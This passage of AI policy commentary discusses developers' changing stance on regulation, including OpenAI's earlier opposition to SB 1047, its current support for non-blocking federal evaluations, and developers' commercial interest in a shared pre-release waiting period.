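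Developers' requests for rules make a lasting law more plausible than it was in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI now wants mandatory federal evaluations, but ones that couldn't block a release, and its president was funding Leading the Future in the same election cycle. Still, developers have a commercial interest in a short wait before release that binds all of them, and that interest doesn't depend on public fear.
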